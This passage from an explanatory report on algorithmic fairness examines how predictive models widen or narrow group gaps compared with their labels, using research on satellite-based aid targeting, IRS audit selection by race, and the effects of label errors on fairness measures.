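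- Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, propose a measure based on how well one attribute can be predicted from another. They object that some earlier measures fail when the dataset is balanced and others can't detect a reduction in bias.
- *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) counts a result as amplification when a language model's difference between groups runs in a different direction from the difference in the clinical notes.

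*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data amplified the racial disparity by 20.58%. That figure is a change in the ratio between two groups' rates, so it can't be compared with an excess gap in percentage points. It also describes the regression, not COMPAS itself.

Leino and colleagues distinguish amplification that can't be removed without lowering accuracy from amplification that better training could remove. Suppose 75% of cases belong to one class, and the classes' average feature values are only half a standard deviation apart. By their formula, the most accurate classifier assigns about 99% of cases to the more common class. If 75% of one group and 25% of another had "yes" labels, and the classifier could identify the groups, it would select about 99% of the first group and 1% of the second, and any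 correction would lower its accuracy.

The avoidable part arises when a model gives too much weight to many weak features. Leino and colleagues showed this for classifiers trained on too little data by gradient descent, a method that improves a model in small steps. Removing such features from software that classified celebrity photographs as "attractive" or not eliminated 95% of the excess predictions without harming accuracy. The interview software may have had a similar problem because it had far more features than students, although random forests do not use gradient descent.

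*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* tests how the ease of recognising a group affects whether a model amplifies bias. The researchers blended pictures of the class that the model had to predict with pictures of the group. When the group picture was faint, the model made predictions that were less biased than the labels. As the group picture became more visible than the class picture, the model began to amplify the bias by increasing amounts. In the formula, a visible group raises K and a hard-to-recognise class lowers L.

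The same study found that amplification was lowest at an intermediate model size. Small models relied on the group because it was the easiest thing to recognise. Large models could use both group and class, and the researchers suspect that they used the group to make their predictions more confident. Minimising amplification also took more regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) than maximising accuracy. The study used artificial groups in small images, so the results may not carry over to interviews or essays.

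Wang and colleagues found positive amplification for all five science questions they tested. The gap between English learners and other students in the share of top scores grew by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. They attribute this to the training data containing few high-scoring answers from English learners, and they tried adding 20 such answers for each question. Artificial answers, which combined the content of other students' good answers with the style of English learners, reduced the amplification on four questions. Real answers reduced it substantially on two, slightly or moderately on two others, and not at all on the fifth.

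This does not show that scarcity was the cause. Each training set had about 200 answers by English learners, of which perhaps 5 to 25 had earned the top score. Adding 20 more top-scoring answers made top scores far more common among English learners in training than in reality. A model trained on these answers could give the group more top scores because it had learned a higher average for them, whether scarcity or shrinkage had caused the original gap. Adding low-scoring answers in proportion would distinguish the two explanations.

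### Is a gap widened by shrinkage a bias?

Booth and colleagues write that measurement bias exists if groups have the same true labels but the assessment systematically gives them different scores. By this definition, the best guesses in the example with d = 0.3 are biased. At every level of the label, people in group 1 receive higher predictions on average than people in group 2. Among people whom the labels would select, 40% of those in group 1 get a place, compared with 22% of those in group 2.

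The argument against calling it bias compares applicants by their predictions instead of their labels. An employer sees only the predictions, and two applicants with the same best guess have the same expected label. Choosing an applicant from group 2 over one from group 1 with a higher best guess would lower the expected quality of those selected. This is the same disagreement as the one between Cleary's definition, which compares people with equal scores, and Cole's, which compares people who could succeed.

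The dispute affected employment testing policy in the United States. The National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) evaluated a Department of Labor policy of adjusting scores on an aptitude test by racial group. The committee concluded that the adjustment was scientifically justified, because the test predicted job performance only modestly and the resulting errors affected minority workers more. Congress banned such adjustments in 1991.

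Better information is another remedy, and it doesn't require group-specific scores. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) imagine a college that stops reading application essays. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays then get no credit for them. If excellent essays are rarer in their group, the college also gains a reason to count group membership against applicants, because membership now helps predict the quality of the unread essay.

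Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a general version of this result for models that lump different applicants together and give them all the same average score. Under their assumptions, there is always a more complex model that selects better applicants and more members of the disadvantaged group. The developer's choice of what to measure is therefore partly responsible for the widened gap, even if the model makes the best use of its features. The proof does not guarantee that a particular new feature will help, since a feature may be informative about one group and useless for the other.

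"Bias" is a reasonable word for the effect if it means that equally qualified people have unequal chances, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the model underestimates a group's average, since the average of the best guesses is correct for each group. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by reporting K and L alongside the excess gap.

For yes/no decisions, Plecko and Bareinboim propose that regulators decide explicitly whether thresholding may add to a disparity. US law allows some practices that affect groups unequally if they serve a business necessity. Under what they call weak necessity, decisions could reproduce a justified difference in outcomes, but thresholding would not be allowed to add to it. Strong necessity would allow thresholding to add any amount. The hiring company with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 would meet strong necessity even though it hired every man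 and no women. A lottery in which each applicant's chance of being hired equalled their predicted probability would meet weak necessity, with an expected gap of 2 points. The lottery's decisions would match the labels 50.02% of the time, compared with 51% for the cutoff.

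## What has it shown in aid targeting and tax audits?

In simulated aid programmes, predictions from satellite images mostly narrowed the gap between rural and urban areas, which disadvantaged the poorer rural areas. In simulated tax audits, predictions widened the gap between Black and non-Black taxpayers, but the choice of what to predict had a larger effect.

### Aid for the poorest regions

Household surveys are expensive, so governments often lack recent data on where poor people live. A model can learn how wealth relates to satellite images in surveyed places, then predict wealth everywhere else. Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used such predictions to direct aid.

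Aiken and colleagues tested how this affects rural and urban areas in ten countries. Their label was each region's average wealth, usually measured by what households own, but by income in the United States and estimated consumption in India. In each country, they trained a linear model on 75% of the regions, predicted wealth in the other 25%, and gave aid to the poorest fifth of those. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

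The published figures give the rural share of the regions that receive aid, not selection rates. In Peru, this share was 97.4% when regions were chosen by surveyed wealth and 92.4% when they were chosen by predicted wealth. A group's selection rate is its share of the regions receiving aid, multiplied by the 20% quota and divided by its share of all regions. Rural regions make up 38.8% of Peru's total, so choosing by surveyed wealth selects 97.4% × 20% / 38.8%, or 50.2%, of them. Choosing by predicted wealth lowers the rural rate to 47.6% and raises the urban rate from 0.9% to 2.5%.

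Each gap in the table is the rural selection rate minus the urban rate, in percentage points, calculated from the published shares before rounding.

| Country | Rural share of aid, survey | Rural share of aid, predictions | Label-based gap | Prediction-based gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | 49.3 | 45.2 | −4.1 |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | 55.9 | 51.9 | −4.0 |
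| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | 35.4 | 32.6 | −2.8 |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | 25.0 | 22.2 | −2.8 |
| India | 99.97% | 99.3% | 21.1 | 18.5 | −2.6 |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | 28.3 | 26.3 | −2.0 |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | 27.7 | 26.3 | −1.3 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | 32.8 | 31.7 | −1.1 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | 6.7 | 8.4 | +1.7 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | 22.8 | 25.7 | +2.9 |

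Compared with survey wealth, the predictions give rural areas too little aid in eight countries and too much in the Philippines and the United States. In the eight countries, the predictions narrow the gap between rural and urban selection rates. The gap under survey wealth reflects greater measured poverty in rural areas, so narrowing it moves aid away from the poorer group.

The results for India show why the selection rates are worth calculating. The rural share of aid falls by only 0.7 percentage points, the smallest change in the table. But only about 6% of India's regions are urban, so this shift raises the selection rate for urban regions from 0.1% to 2.6%.

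The number of aid places involved is small. In Peru's test group, 57 of about 283 regions receive aid, and the predictions move about three of those places from rural to urban regions. Aiken and colleagues report that all ten changes are statistically significant, but their test probably overstates the certainty of the results because the 100 splits reuse the same surveys. The direction of the change does not seem to depend on the 20% quota, since a summary across all possible quotas has the same sign in every country.

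The rural share understates how many places go to the wrong regions. Only 54% to 71% of the regions selected using the predictions were among the poorest fifth according to the surveys. Most of these errors don't affect the rural share because one rural region replaces another. The predictions also ranked regions less accurately within urban areas, within rural areas, or both, than across the whole country. Aiken and colleagues suspect that the images mainly help the model tell cities from countryside. That distinction doesn't help a programme that operates only in cities or only in rural areas.

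### Why the direction differs between countries

Any inaccurate measure of wealth could take aid away from rural areas, because random errors tend to narrow the measured wealth gap between rural and urban areas, as with the "noisy copies" discussed earlier. To test whether random error explains the results, Aiken and colleagues added random noise to the survey wealth, with the same mean squared error as the satellite predictions. In most countries, both the noisy labels and the predictions ranked rural areas as richer than they were, and the noisy labels usually did so more. In the Philippines and the United States, targeting based on the noisy labels gave rural areas too little aid, while targeting based on the predictions gave them too much, so random error can't explain the result in those two countries.

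The published comparison probably understates the contrast between random noise and the model's errors, because the noisy labels rank regions more accurately than the predictions do. In Peru, the model explains 69% of the variance in wealth, so the noise has 31% of the variance of the survey labels. The noisy labels then have a correlation of 1/√1.31, or 0.87, with survey wealth, compared with 0.83 for the predictions. Lowering the noisy labels' correlation to 0.83 would take more noise, which would move even more aid away from rural areas.

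Aiken and colleagues propose two causes that work in opposite directions:

- **Predictions move towards the average.** The model overestimates wealth in rural areas and underestimates it in urban areas, so rural areas receive too little aid.
- **The model relies on signs of urbanisation.** If it mostly recognises buildings and roads, it will rate poor urban neighbourhoods as wealthy. The programme then misses the urban poor, and rural areas receive too much aid.

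The first explanation is incomplete, because shrinkage generally takes aid places away from rural areas only if it reduces the difference between the urban and rural averages more than it reduces the variation within each group.

The evidence for both causes is weak. Aiken and colleagues checked whether rural areas received less aid in random splits where the predictions lost more variation. The correlation had the expected sign in all ten countries, but the strongest, in Kenya, was only −0.31. They also checked whether rural areas received more aid when predicted wealth was more closely related to predicted urbanisation. This correlation was 0.47 in the United States but between −0.11 and 0.19 elsewhere. With 100 splits, correlations weaker than about 0.2 could easily arise by chance.

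Comparing countries is also inconclusive. Aiken and colleagues associate too much rural aid with a weak link between urbanisation and wealth. The rank correlation between the two is 0.28 in the United States and 0.53 in the Philippines, where rural areas received too much aid, but it is similar in India (0.30) and Mexico (0.51), where they received too little. The Philippines and the United States have the least accurate predictions of the ten countries, but India's are almost as inaccurate.

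### Why corrections need to know which areas are rural

Aiken and colleagues tested two corrections. One of them, mean calibration, adds one constant to the predictions for all rural regions and another for all urban regions, so that each group's average prediction matches its average wealth in the training data. This increased aid to rural areas in every country. It often helped where they had received too little, but it could make the problem worse in the Philippines and the United States. In Mexico, it overcorrected and gave rural areas too much.

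Threshold calibration gives rural and urban regions separate cutoffs, chosen to reproduce each group's selection rate in the training data. With this correction, the rural share of aid was statistically indistinguishable from the survey-based share in all ten countries. This is expected because the method sets the group totals directly. The ranking within each group stays the same, so the correction does not help the programme find the poorest villages.

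Mean calibration and threshold calibration treat rural and urban regions differently, so they require knowing which regions are rural wherever the programme operates. When the researchers predicted this from the satellite images instead, mean calibration brought no significant improvement in most countries, and threshold calibration did not reduce the bias. This is probably because predictions of wealth and urbanisation use much the same information. For instance, if a poor urban neighbourhood looks rural in the images, the correction will treat it as rural.

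A correction that treats all regions alike would avoid this requirement but would not change who receives aid under a quota. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) proposes one such correction for satellite-based wealth predictions. It estimates how strongly the predictions shrink towards the average, then stretches them by the same factor. This serves its purpose of helping researchers estimate how much an aid project raised wealth, but the poorest 20% of regions stay the same.

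### Other research on aid targeting

Some studies report a related statistic for one group at a time. Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, subtract the true share of a group living on less than $1.90 a day from the share a model predicts. They call this difference "demographic parity", a term that usually means something else. A positive value means the group would receive too much aid relative to the labels. Subtracting one group's value from another's gives the excess gap.

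Soman and colleagues analysed data from Togo, where the government had used mobile phone records to choose recipients of emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. They tested five strategies for deciding whom to survey next, including one that favoured regions where predicted poverty was too low. None clearly improved accuracy or fairness compared with surveying people at random.

More recent research has tested whether predictions identify the right places, without calculating an excess gap. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, combined phone records and satellite data to rank 13,985 local areas in Sri Lanka. Their label was an index of household assets and living conditions from the 2012 census. The quarter of areas predicted to be poorest included 83% of the areas in the poorest quarter according to the index.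 Selecting the quarter that was darkest at night found only 45% of them.

A different label would have changed which areas received aid. Algama and colleagues compared the asset index with a consumption-based measure of poverty across 331 larger administrative divisions. Only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets. A programme that targeted the 25 poorest divisions by assets would therefore miss eight of the 25 poorest by consumption, even if its model predicted the asset index perfectly.

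The asset index also makes it hard to evaluate aid to cities. All 1,925 local areas that counted as poor in the training data were rural, so any programme that used the index to select up to 1,925 areas would give no aid to urban areas. A model could match the label-based gap only by also selecting no urban areas. Algama and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean there is no urban poverty. The predictions also ranked areas less accurately within cities (a correlation of 0.52) than within rural areas (0.76).

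Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (*Beyond Point Predictions*, 2026) studied about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Their satellite model explained 75% of the variance in wealth, about as much as the best earlier models. But when they used it to classify neighbourhoods by a fixed poverty line, it put 20% of the poor ones above the line and 13% of the others below it. They propose surveying the neighbourhoods where the model is uncertain, while limiting the share of eligible neighbourhoods that an aid programme excludes. The limit applies to eligible neighbourhoods as a whole, so the programme could still exclude poor urban neighbourhoods more often than poor rural ones.

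### Why tax audits need a random sample

Aiken and colleagues had labels for every region they tested, but the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally has to audit a person to learn how much tax they failed to report. It audited about 0.5% of returns for the 2014 tax year, and it chose most of those because it suspected a problem. Past decisions therefore determine which people have labels, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Lenders face it too, because they can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

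Using only the available labels can make a biased selection method look accurate. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 taxpayers, and 10% of each group owe additional tax. The tax authority audits 100 people in group 1 and finds that 50 owe tax. It audits 20 people in group 2 and finds that 10 do. An evaluator who treats unaudited taxpayers as compliant will wrongly conclude that 5% of group 1 and 1% of group 2 owe tax, and that auditing group 1 five times as often is justified.

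*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using random audits. Each year, the IRS examines a random sample of returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax goes unreported. It samples some types of return more heavily than others, so the researchers weighted the results to represent all taxpayers. They used 71,878 of these audits, from 2010 to 2014. Because the IRS did not choose these returns on suspicion, the researchers could simulate any selection rule on the sample and see what the audits would have found.

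Their simulations cover only people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and moderate incomes. The credit is refundable, meaning the government pays out whatever remains after the credit reduces a person's tax to zero. In 2014, the IRS audited 1.45% of claimants, compared with 0.31% of other taxpayers. By the researchers' preferred calculation, differences in audit rates among claimants account for 70% to 73% of the overall racial disparity. Other ways of dividing up the disparity give 32% to 83%.

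Random audits can still miss unreported income. Elzayn and colleagues expect this to matter little for EITC claimants, because earlier research found the problem mainly among people with the highest incomes. This reasoning is weaker for claimants who appear poor only because they hid a large business income, and these claimants are important in the simulations.

### How the researchers estimated race

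The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways.

The probabilistic estimate divides each person between the groups, so someone with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black taxpayer. The linear estimate fits a straight line to the audit rate as this probability changes, then compares the rates the line predicts at 0% and 100%.

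Under certain conditions, the probabilistic estimate is too low and the linear estimate too high, so the true gap lies between them. The researchers tested these conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The conditions held for EITC claimants and for taxpayers overall. Among claimants, the gap in actual audit rates was 1.96 percentage points by the probabilistic estimate and 2.90 by the linear estimate. Black claimants were therefore 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as non-Black claimants.

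### Audit rates under different selection rules

The next table uses the probabilistic estimates. Each simulated rule selects 1.45% of EITC claimants, the same share as the IRS selected. Two of the rules are oracle selections, which use the true amounts that the random audits found. The IRS could not use these rules, because it doesn't know the amounts before an audit. The other two use predictions from random forests that the researchers trained on the same data, with much the same information as the IRS has.

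| Claimants selected by | Black | Non-Black | Gap, Black minus non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 points |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 points |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 points |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 points |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 points |

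Total underreporting is all the tax a person failed to report. Credit overclaims are the part that comes from claiming too much of the EITC or two other refundable credits.

The excess gap is −0.37 points for total underreporting and +0.67 points for credit overclaims. In both cases, the predictions widen the gap that the true labels already produce. Switching the true label from total underreporting to credit overclaims has a bigger effect. It reverses the gap and moves it by 1.97 points, about three times the 0.67-point excess gap.

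The choice of label also changes the excess gap measured for the actual audits. It is 0.88 points compared with selection by true credit overclaims and 2.85 points compared with selection by true total underreporting. An evaluator would treat more than half of the 1.96-point gap as already present in the labels if the label were credit overclaims, but none of it if the label were total underreporting.

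### Why changing the target reverses the gap

The two labels identify different kinds of error. When the researchers selected returns by true credit overclaims, 80% had a wrongly claimed child or other dependant, and 27% had underreported business income. When they selected by true total underreporting, 27% had a wrongly claimed dependant and 86% had underreported business income.

The EITC was worth at most $6,143 in 2014, but there is no limit on how much business income a person can hide. The largest cases of underreporting therefore tend to involve business owners with substantial incomes who reported so little that they appeared to qualify for the credit. About 0.21% of non-Black claimants were among the top 1% of business-income underreporters, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants.

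Errors about dependants were more common among Black claimants, at 27% compared with 16%. Elzayn and colleagues point to differences in family structure as a possible explanation, though they don't establish the cause. The credit's rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

The result for total underreporting depends on auditing only the most extreme cases. Black claimants generally had higher amounts of underreporting than non-Black claimants, but fewer of the very largest amounts, so the oracle selected them at a lower rate at every audit rate the researchers tested, from 0.1% to 3%. If the IRS could audit half of all claimants, the oracle would probably select Black claimants at a higher rate.

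Even so, differences in total underreporting do not explain the racial gap in actual audits. Elzayn and colleagues divided claimants into 11 groups by how much tax they had failed to report. Within every group, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate.

The IRS keeps its exact selection process confidential, but there is good evidence that it focuses on credit overclaims. About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns came from a programme that, according to public documents, is used to find people who are ineligible for credits. The simulated rule based on predicted overclaims also produces a gap close to the actual one. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the decision to prioritise credits is an important cause of the disparity. They note that Congress does not require the IRS to do so.

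Selecting EITC returns for audit by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted overclaims would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these returns costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so total audit costs would increase almost tenfold. The additional underreporting detected would be worth more than the additional cost, but the IRS might have to conduct fewer audits in the short term because it has a limited number of trained staff.

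### Predicting amounts or probabilities

The same tax records can be used to train a model to predict either how much tax a person failed to report or how likely they are to have underreported at all. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared these targets using the same random audits, but they included all taxpayers and grouped them by income instead of race. They judged each model partly by how closely its audit rate in each of ten income groups matched that of an oracle that selects the taxpayers with the largest underreported amounts. This extends the comparison between predictions and labels to more than two groups.

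The oracle audits people with higher incomes more often. A random forest that predicted the probability of underreporting by at least $200 selected almost nobody from the top fifth of incomes. A random forest trained to predict the amount instead had audit rates by income much closer to the oracle's.

| | Predicts probability | Predicts amount |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated underreporting found per year | $3.1 billion | $10.2 billion |
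| Audits that find no substantial error | 3.5% | 23.3% |
| Overlap with the oracle's selections | 0% | 23% |

The model that predicts probabilities rarely selects a compliant taxpayer, but it treats a $300 error the same as a $300,000 one. The model that predicts amounts finds more than three times as much money, but nearly a quarter of its audits find nothing substantial. An evaluator who used a yes/no label as the benchmark would miss that the oracle based on amounts selects a very different group of people.

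Elzayn and colleagues found that switching from predicting amounts to predicting probabilities raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to non-Black claimants when the target was total underreporting, but lowered it when the target was credit overclaims.

### Why the predictions enlarged the gaps

The shrinkage described earlier is a likely reason the tax predictions enlarged both gaps. But the satellite predictions narrowed the gap in eight of ten countries, so an evaluator has to calculate the excess gap for each model rather than assume its direction.

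For credit overclaims, Elzayn and colleagues calculate the excess gap themselves, under the name "excess disparity", and divide it into types of error. Among claimants whom the oracle would not select, the model selected 2.24% of Black claimants and 0.89% of non-Black claimants. Among those whom the oracle would select, it missed 72% of Black claimants and 82% of non-Black claimants. The contributions to the excess gap are:

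| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More wrongful selections of Black claimants | +1.33 points |
| Fewer wrongful omissions of Black claimants | +0.13 points |
| Narrowing that would occur if both groups had the error rates of Black claimants | −0.80 points |
| Total excess gap | +0.67 points |

Most of the increase therefore comes from selecting Black claimants whose true overclaims were not among the largest. Because the omission rates are high, the model and the oracle mostly select different people.

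The excess gap is 0.67 points with the probabilistic estimate of race and 1.01 points with the linear one. The true value lies between these two values only if the conditions for the two estimates also hold for the difference between the model's selections and the oracle's. The check against North Carolina voter records tested those conditions for actual audits, not for this difference.

The IRS's data may be less informative about Black families. The agency uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child. Among children claimed for the EITC, the father's details were missing for 54% of those on Black taxpayers' returns and 37% of those on non-Black taxpayers' returns. The mother's details were missing for roughly 15% of both groups. A Black father who is entitled to claim his child is therefore less likely to have a record that confirms it. This fits with the especially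 large racial gap among unmarried men who claimed dependants, but the researchers could not reveal which features the IRS model uses or test how much the missing details contribute to the gap.

They tested whether their own model needed all its features. Of the 20 most important, six had markedly different distributions by race. Without those six, the model found a similar amount of underreporting at the actual audit rate, and the gap between Black and non-Black claimants was substantially smaller. This result is more encouraging than that of the companion interview study, where a similar step reduced accuracy. But the model only approximates the IRS system, so removing the same features from the real one might not work as well.

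## What happens when the labels themselves are wrong?

The excess gap compares a model with its labels, so errors in the labels become errors in the measure. Line-by-line tax audits provide unusually good labels. Interview ratings, arrest records and medical bills can be much further from what they are meant to represent, and a model can then look unbiased because it reproduces the errors in its labels.

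### The labels have an excess gap too

Let c₁ and c₂ be the selection rates that would result from applying the decision rule to the construct itself. Nobody can observe them, but they show what the measure is missing. Subtracting the construct-based gap, c₁ − c₂, from both halves of the excess gap changes nothing:

(p₁ − p₂) − (t₁ − t₂) = [(p₁ − p₂) − (c₁ − c₂)] − [(t₁ − t₂) − (c₁ − c₂)]

The first bracket is the model's true excess gap, meaning how far its decisions depart from decisions based on the construct. The second is the same quantity for the labels. Therefore:

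measured excess gap = model's true excess gap − labels' excess gap

Suppose that 20% of each group truly qualify, but the labels mark 20% of group 1 and only 12% of group 2 as qualified. The labels then have an excess gap of 8 percentage points.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap | Measured excess gap | True excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 20% | 20% | 0 | | |
| Labels | 20% | 12% | 8 | | 8 |
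| Model that repeats the labels | 20% | 12% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Model that selects 20% of each group | 20% | 20% | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Model that selects 20% and 16% | 20% | 16% | 4 | −4 | 4 |

The model that repeats the labels looks unbiased, and the one that selects both groups at the correct rate looks biased by 8 points in favour of group 2. The model in the last row also appears to favour group 2, although it still selects too few of that group's members.

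If an evaluator doesn't know the labels' errors, the measured bias is compatible with any true bias. In the interview study by Booth and colleagues, the software favoured women on openness by about 8.4 points more than the raters did. The software would be right if the raters had favoured men by that amount relative to the applicants' real openness. The ratings and predictions cannot rule this out.

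Tay and colleagues list differences in ground-truth quality between groups as a source of model bias. If a model reproduces bias from this source, comparing its predictions with the ground truth won't reveal that bias.

### Three kinds of label error

The effect of label errors on the benchmark depends on whether the errors are random or systematic and, if random, whether they are equally large in each group. The examples below use two groups of equal size, normally distributed scores and a rule that selects the top 10%.

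**Random error of equal size** makes raters sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, so the labels resemble the "noisy copies" in the earlier example. Cohen's d for the labels is then d for the construct multiplied by the square root of the reliability. The averaged ratings in the interview study had a reliability of 0.67, so d would be multiplied by 0.82. A true d of 0.3 would become about 0.25, and the gap in selection rates would fall from 5.2 to about 4.3 percentage points.

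Random errors in the labels average out, so they do not change the best guesses of a model trained on enough data. The prediction-based gap stays the same while the label-based gap shrinks, which makes the model seem to widen the gap more than it does. The excess gap for the "best guesses" described earlier was 4.6 points when measured against exact labels, and would be about 5.5 against labels with a reliability of 0.67.

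In the interview study, the raters' d of −0.11 for hireability implies a d of about −0.13 for hireability itself, if their errors were purely random. The predictions had a d of −0.37, so correcting for these errors reduces the discrepancy only from 0.26 to 0.24. When a model narrows a gap, random label errors instead make the narrowing look smaller than it is. If the household surveys in the aid-targeting research contained random errors of similar size in rural and urban areas, satellite-based targeting probably disadvantaged rural areas more than the measured excess gaps suggest.

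Random error in the labels can change selection rates when it is larger for one group than for the other. Suppose the construct has the same average and a variance of 1 in both groups. The labels are exact for group 1 but contain random error with a variance of 0.5 for group 2. The labels then have the same average in both groups, but their variance is 1 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2. A rule that selects the top 10% by label selects about 7.7% of group 1 and 12.3% of group 2, because the error moves more members of group 2 above the cutoff than below it.

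Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) analyse this effect in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* and suggest that it arises when evaluators have less experience with one group. A college's recruiters, for example, may judge applicants from their own country's schools more accurately than applicants from abroad. Selecting fewer than half of the candidates favours the group with noisier scores, while selecting more than half favours the other group.

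They also prove that requiring equal selection rates raises the average true quality of the people selected. In the example, that average rises from 1.55 to 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The proof assumes that true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, that the scores are right on average, and that the decision maker otherwise ignores group membership. Under these conditions, the label-based gap is a poor benchmark even for an employer who cares only about quality.

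A model trained on such labels may not reproduce the gap, since the random errors average out. If it selected 10% of each group, as it should, its measured excess gap would be about 4.5 points in favour of group 1. An evaluator would conclude the model was biased against the group with the noisier labels.

Labels may also contain systematic error, such as when raters consistently mark one group down. If the groups are equal but every label in group 2 is 0.2 standard deviations too low, the rule selects 11.7% of group 1 and 8.3% of group 2 when applied to the labels. Unlike random error, this error does not average out as the model learns from more people. High reliability does not rule it out, because reliability reflects how well raters agree, and raters who share a prejudice can agree perfectly.

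The last column of this table gives the result for a model whose decisions have the correct gap.

| Error in the labels | True gap (group 1 − group 2) | Label-based gap | Measured excess gap of a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal in both groups | 5.2 | 4.3 | +0.9 |
| Random, only in group 2 | 0 | −4.5 | +4.5 |
| Systematic, against group 2 | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

Real labels can contain all of these errors at once. Raters who know little about a group might judge its members both more harshly and less consistently. Under a top-10% rule, these two errors would partly cancel out in the label-based gap, even though both harm able members of the group.

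### Errors in yes/no labels

Yes/no labels can be wrong in two ways. In group 1, let m₁ be the share of qualified people whom the labels mark "no", and f₁ the share of unqualified people whom they mark "yes". The share of the group with a "yes" label is then

t₁ = (1 − m₁)c₁ + f₁(1 − c₁),

and similarly for group 2. Subtracting the true rate from each group's label rate gives the labels' excess gap:

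[f₁(1 − c₁) − m₁c₁] − [f₂(1 − c₂) − m₂c₂]

In the opening example, the labels miss 40% of the qualified people in group 2 (m₂ = 0.4) and make no other errors. The formula gives 0.4 × 20%, or 8 percentage points.

When few people in a group qualify, a low rate of false "yes" labels can change the group's label rate more than a high rate of false "no" labels. If 5% qualify, wrongly labeling a fifth of them "no" lowers the label rate by 1 point, but wrongly labeling 2% of the others "yes" raises it by 1.9 points. If both groups have the same false "no" rate m and false "yes" rate f, the label-based gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f, just as it is for a model with equal error rates across groups.

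*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studies label errors in programs such as COMPAS, which predict reoffending. Developers and auditors of these programs want to know who reoffends, but their labels record who is arrested again. Some people reoffend without being caught, and their share may differ by race. To simplify the analysis, Fogliato and colleagues assume that nobody is arrested for an offence they didn't commit and that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants. The remaining unknown is the share of White defendants who reoffended without being arrested.

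If that share were 12%, Black and White defendants would have reoffended at the same rate, and label error would account for the entire difference in rearrests. Wang and Russakovsky's finding of almost no bias amplification in COMPAS would then mean that the program had reproduced a difference of about 12 points that did not exist in offending. The 12% figure is hypothetical. According to the research that Fogliato and colleagues cite, differences in policing have little effect on arrests for violent crime. They probably do affect arrests for drug offences, where Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested even though White people are at least as likely to use or sell drugs.

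Under these assumptions, the excess gap is easier to correct than the error rates. Correcting it requires only the number of undetected reoffenders, whereas correcting the error rates also requires knowing how the program scored them. Measured by arrests, White defendants had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%, while Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. The true racial difference in false positive rates is smaller than measured only if the program rated less than 23% of the undetected reoffenders as high risk. The true difference in false negative rates is smaller than measured only if it rated more than 52% of them as high risk. These conditions cannot both hold, so if any White reoffenders went undetected, at least one of the two differences is larger than measured.

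### Do other fairness criteria fare better?

Checking error rates against wrong labels does not expose a model that repeats those labels. In the opening example, such a model appears to make no errors, though it misses 40% of the qualified people in group 2. A model that selects exactly the qualified people appears worse, with a false positive rate of 0% in group 1 and 9% in group 2, because the labels mark some qualified people as unqualified.

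Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, work out which fairness criteria still hold despite such errors. In their model, a firm accepts everyone whose score is above a cutoff, which can differ between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. People with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. The firm chooses the most profitable cutoffs that satisfy a fairness criterion on the faulty labels, and the researchers check whether those cutoffs also satisfy it on the true labels. They assume that the chance of a wrong label is the same at every score.

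The table gives their results for three criteria. The last column follows from the formula for yes/no labels.

| Label error | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Excess gap of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified people in the disadvantaged group have the label "unqualified" | Holds | Holds | Violated | Violated |
| Some unqualified people in the advantaged group have the label "qualified" | Holds | Violated in general | Holds | Violated |

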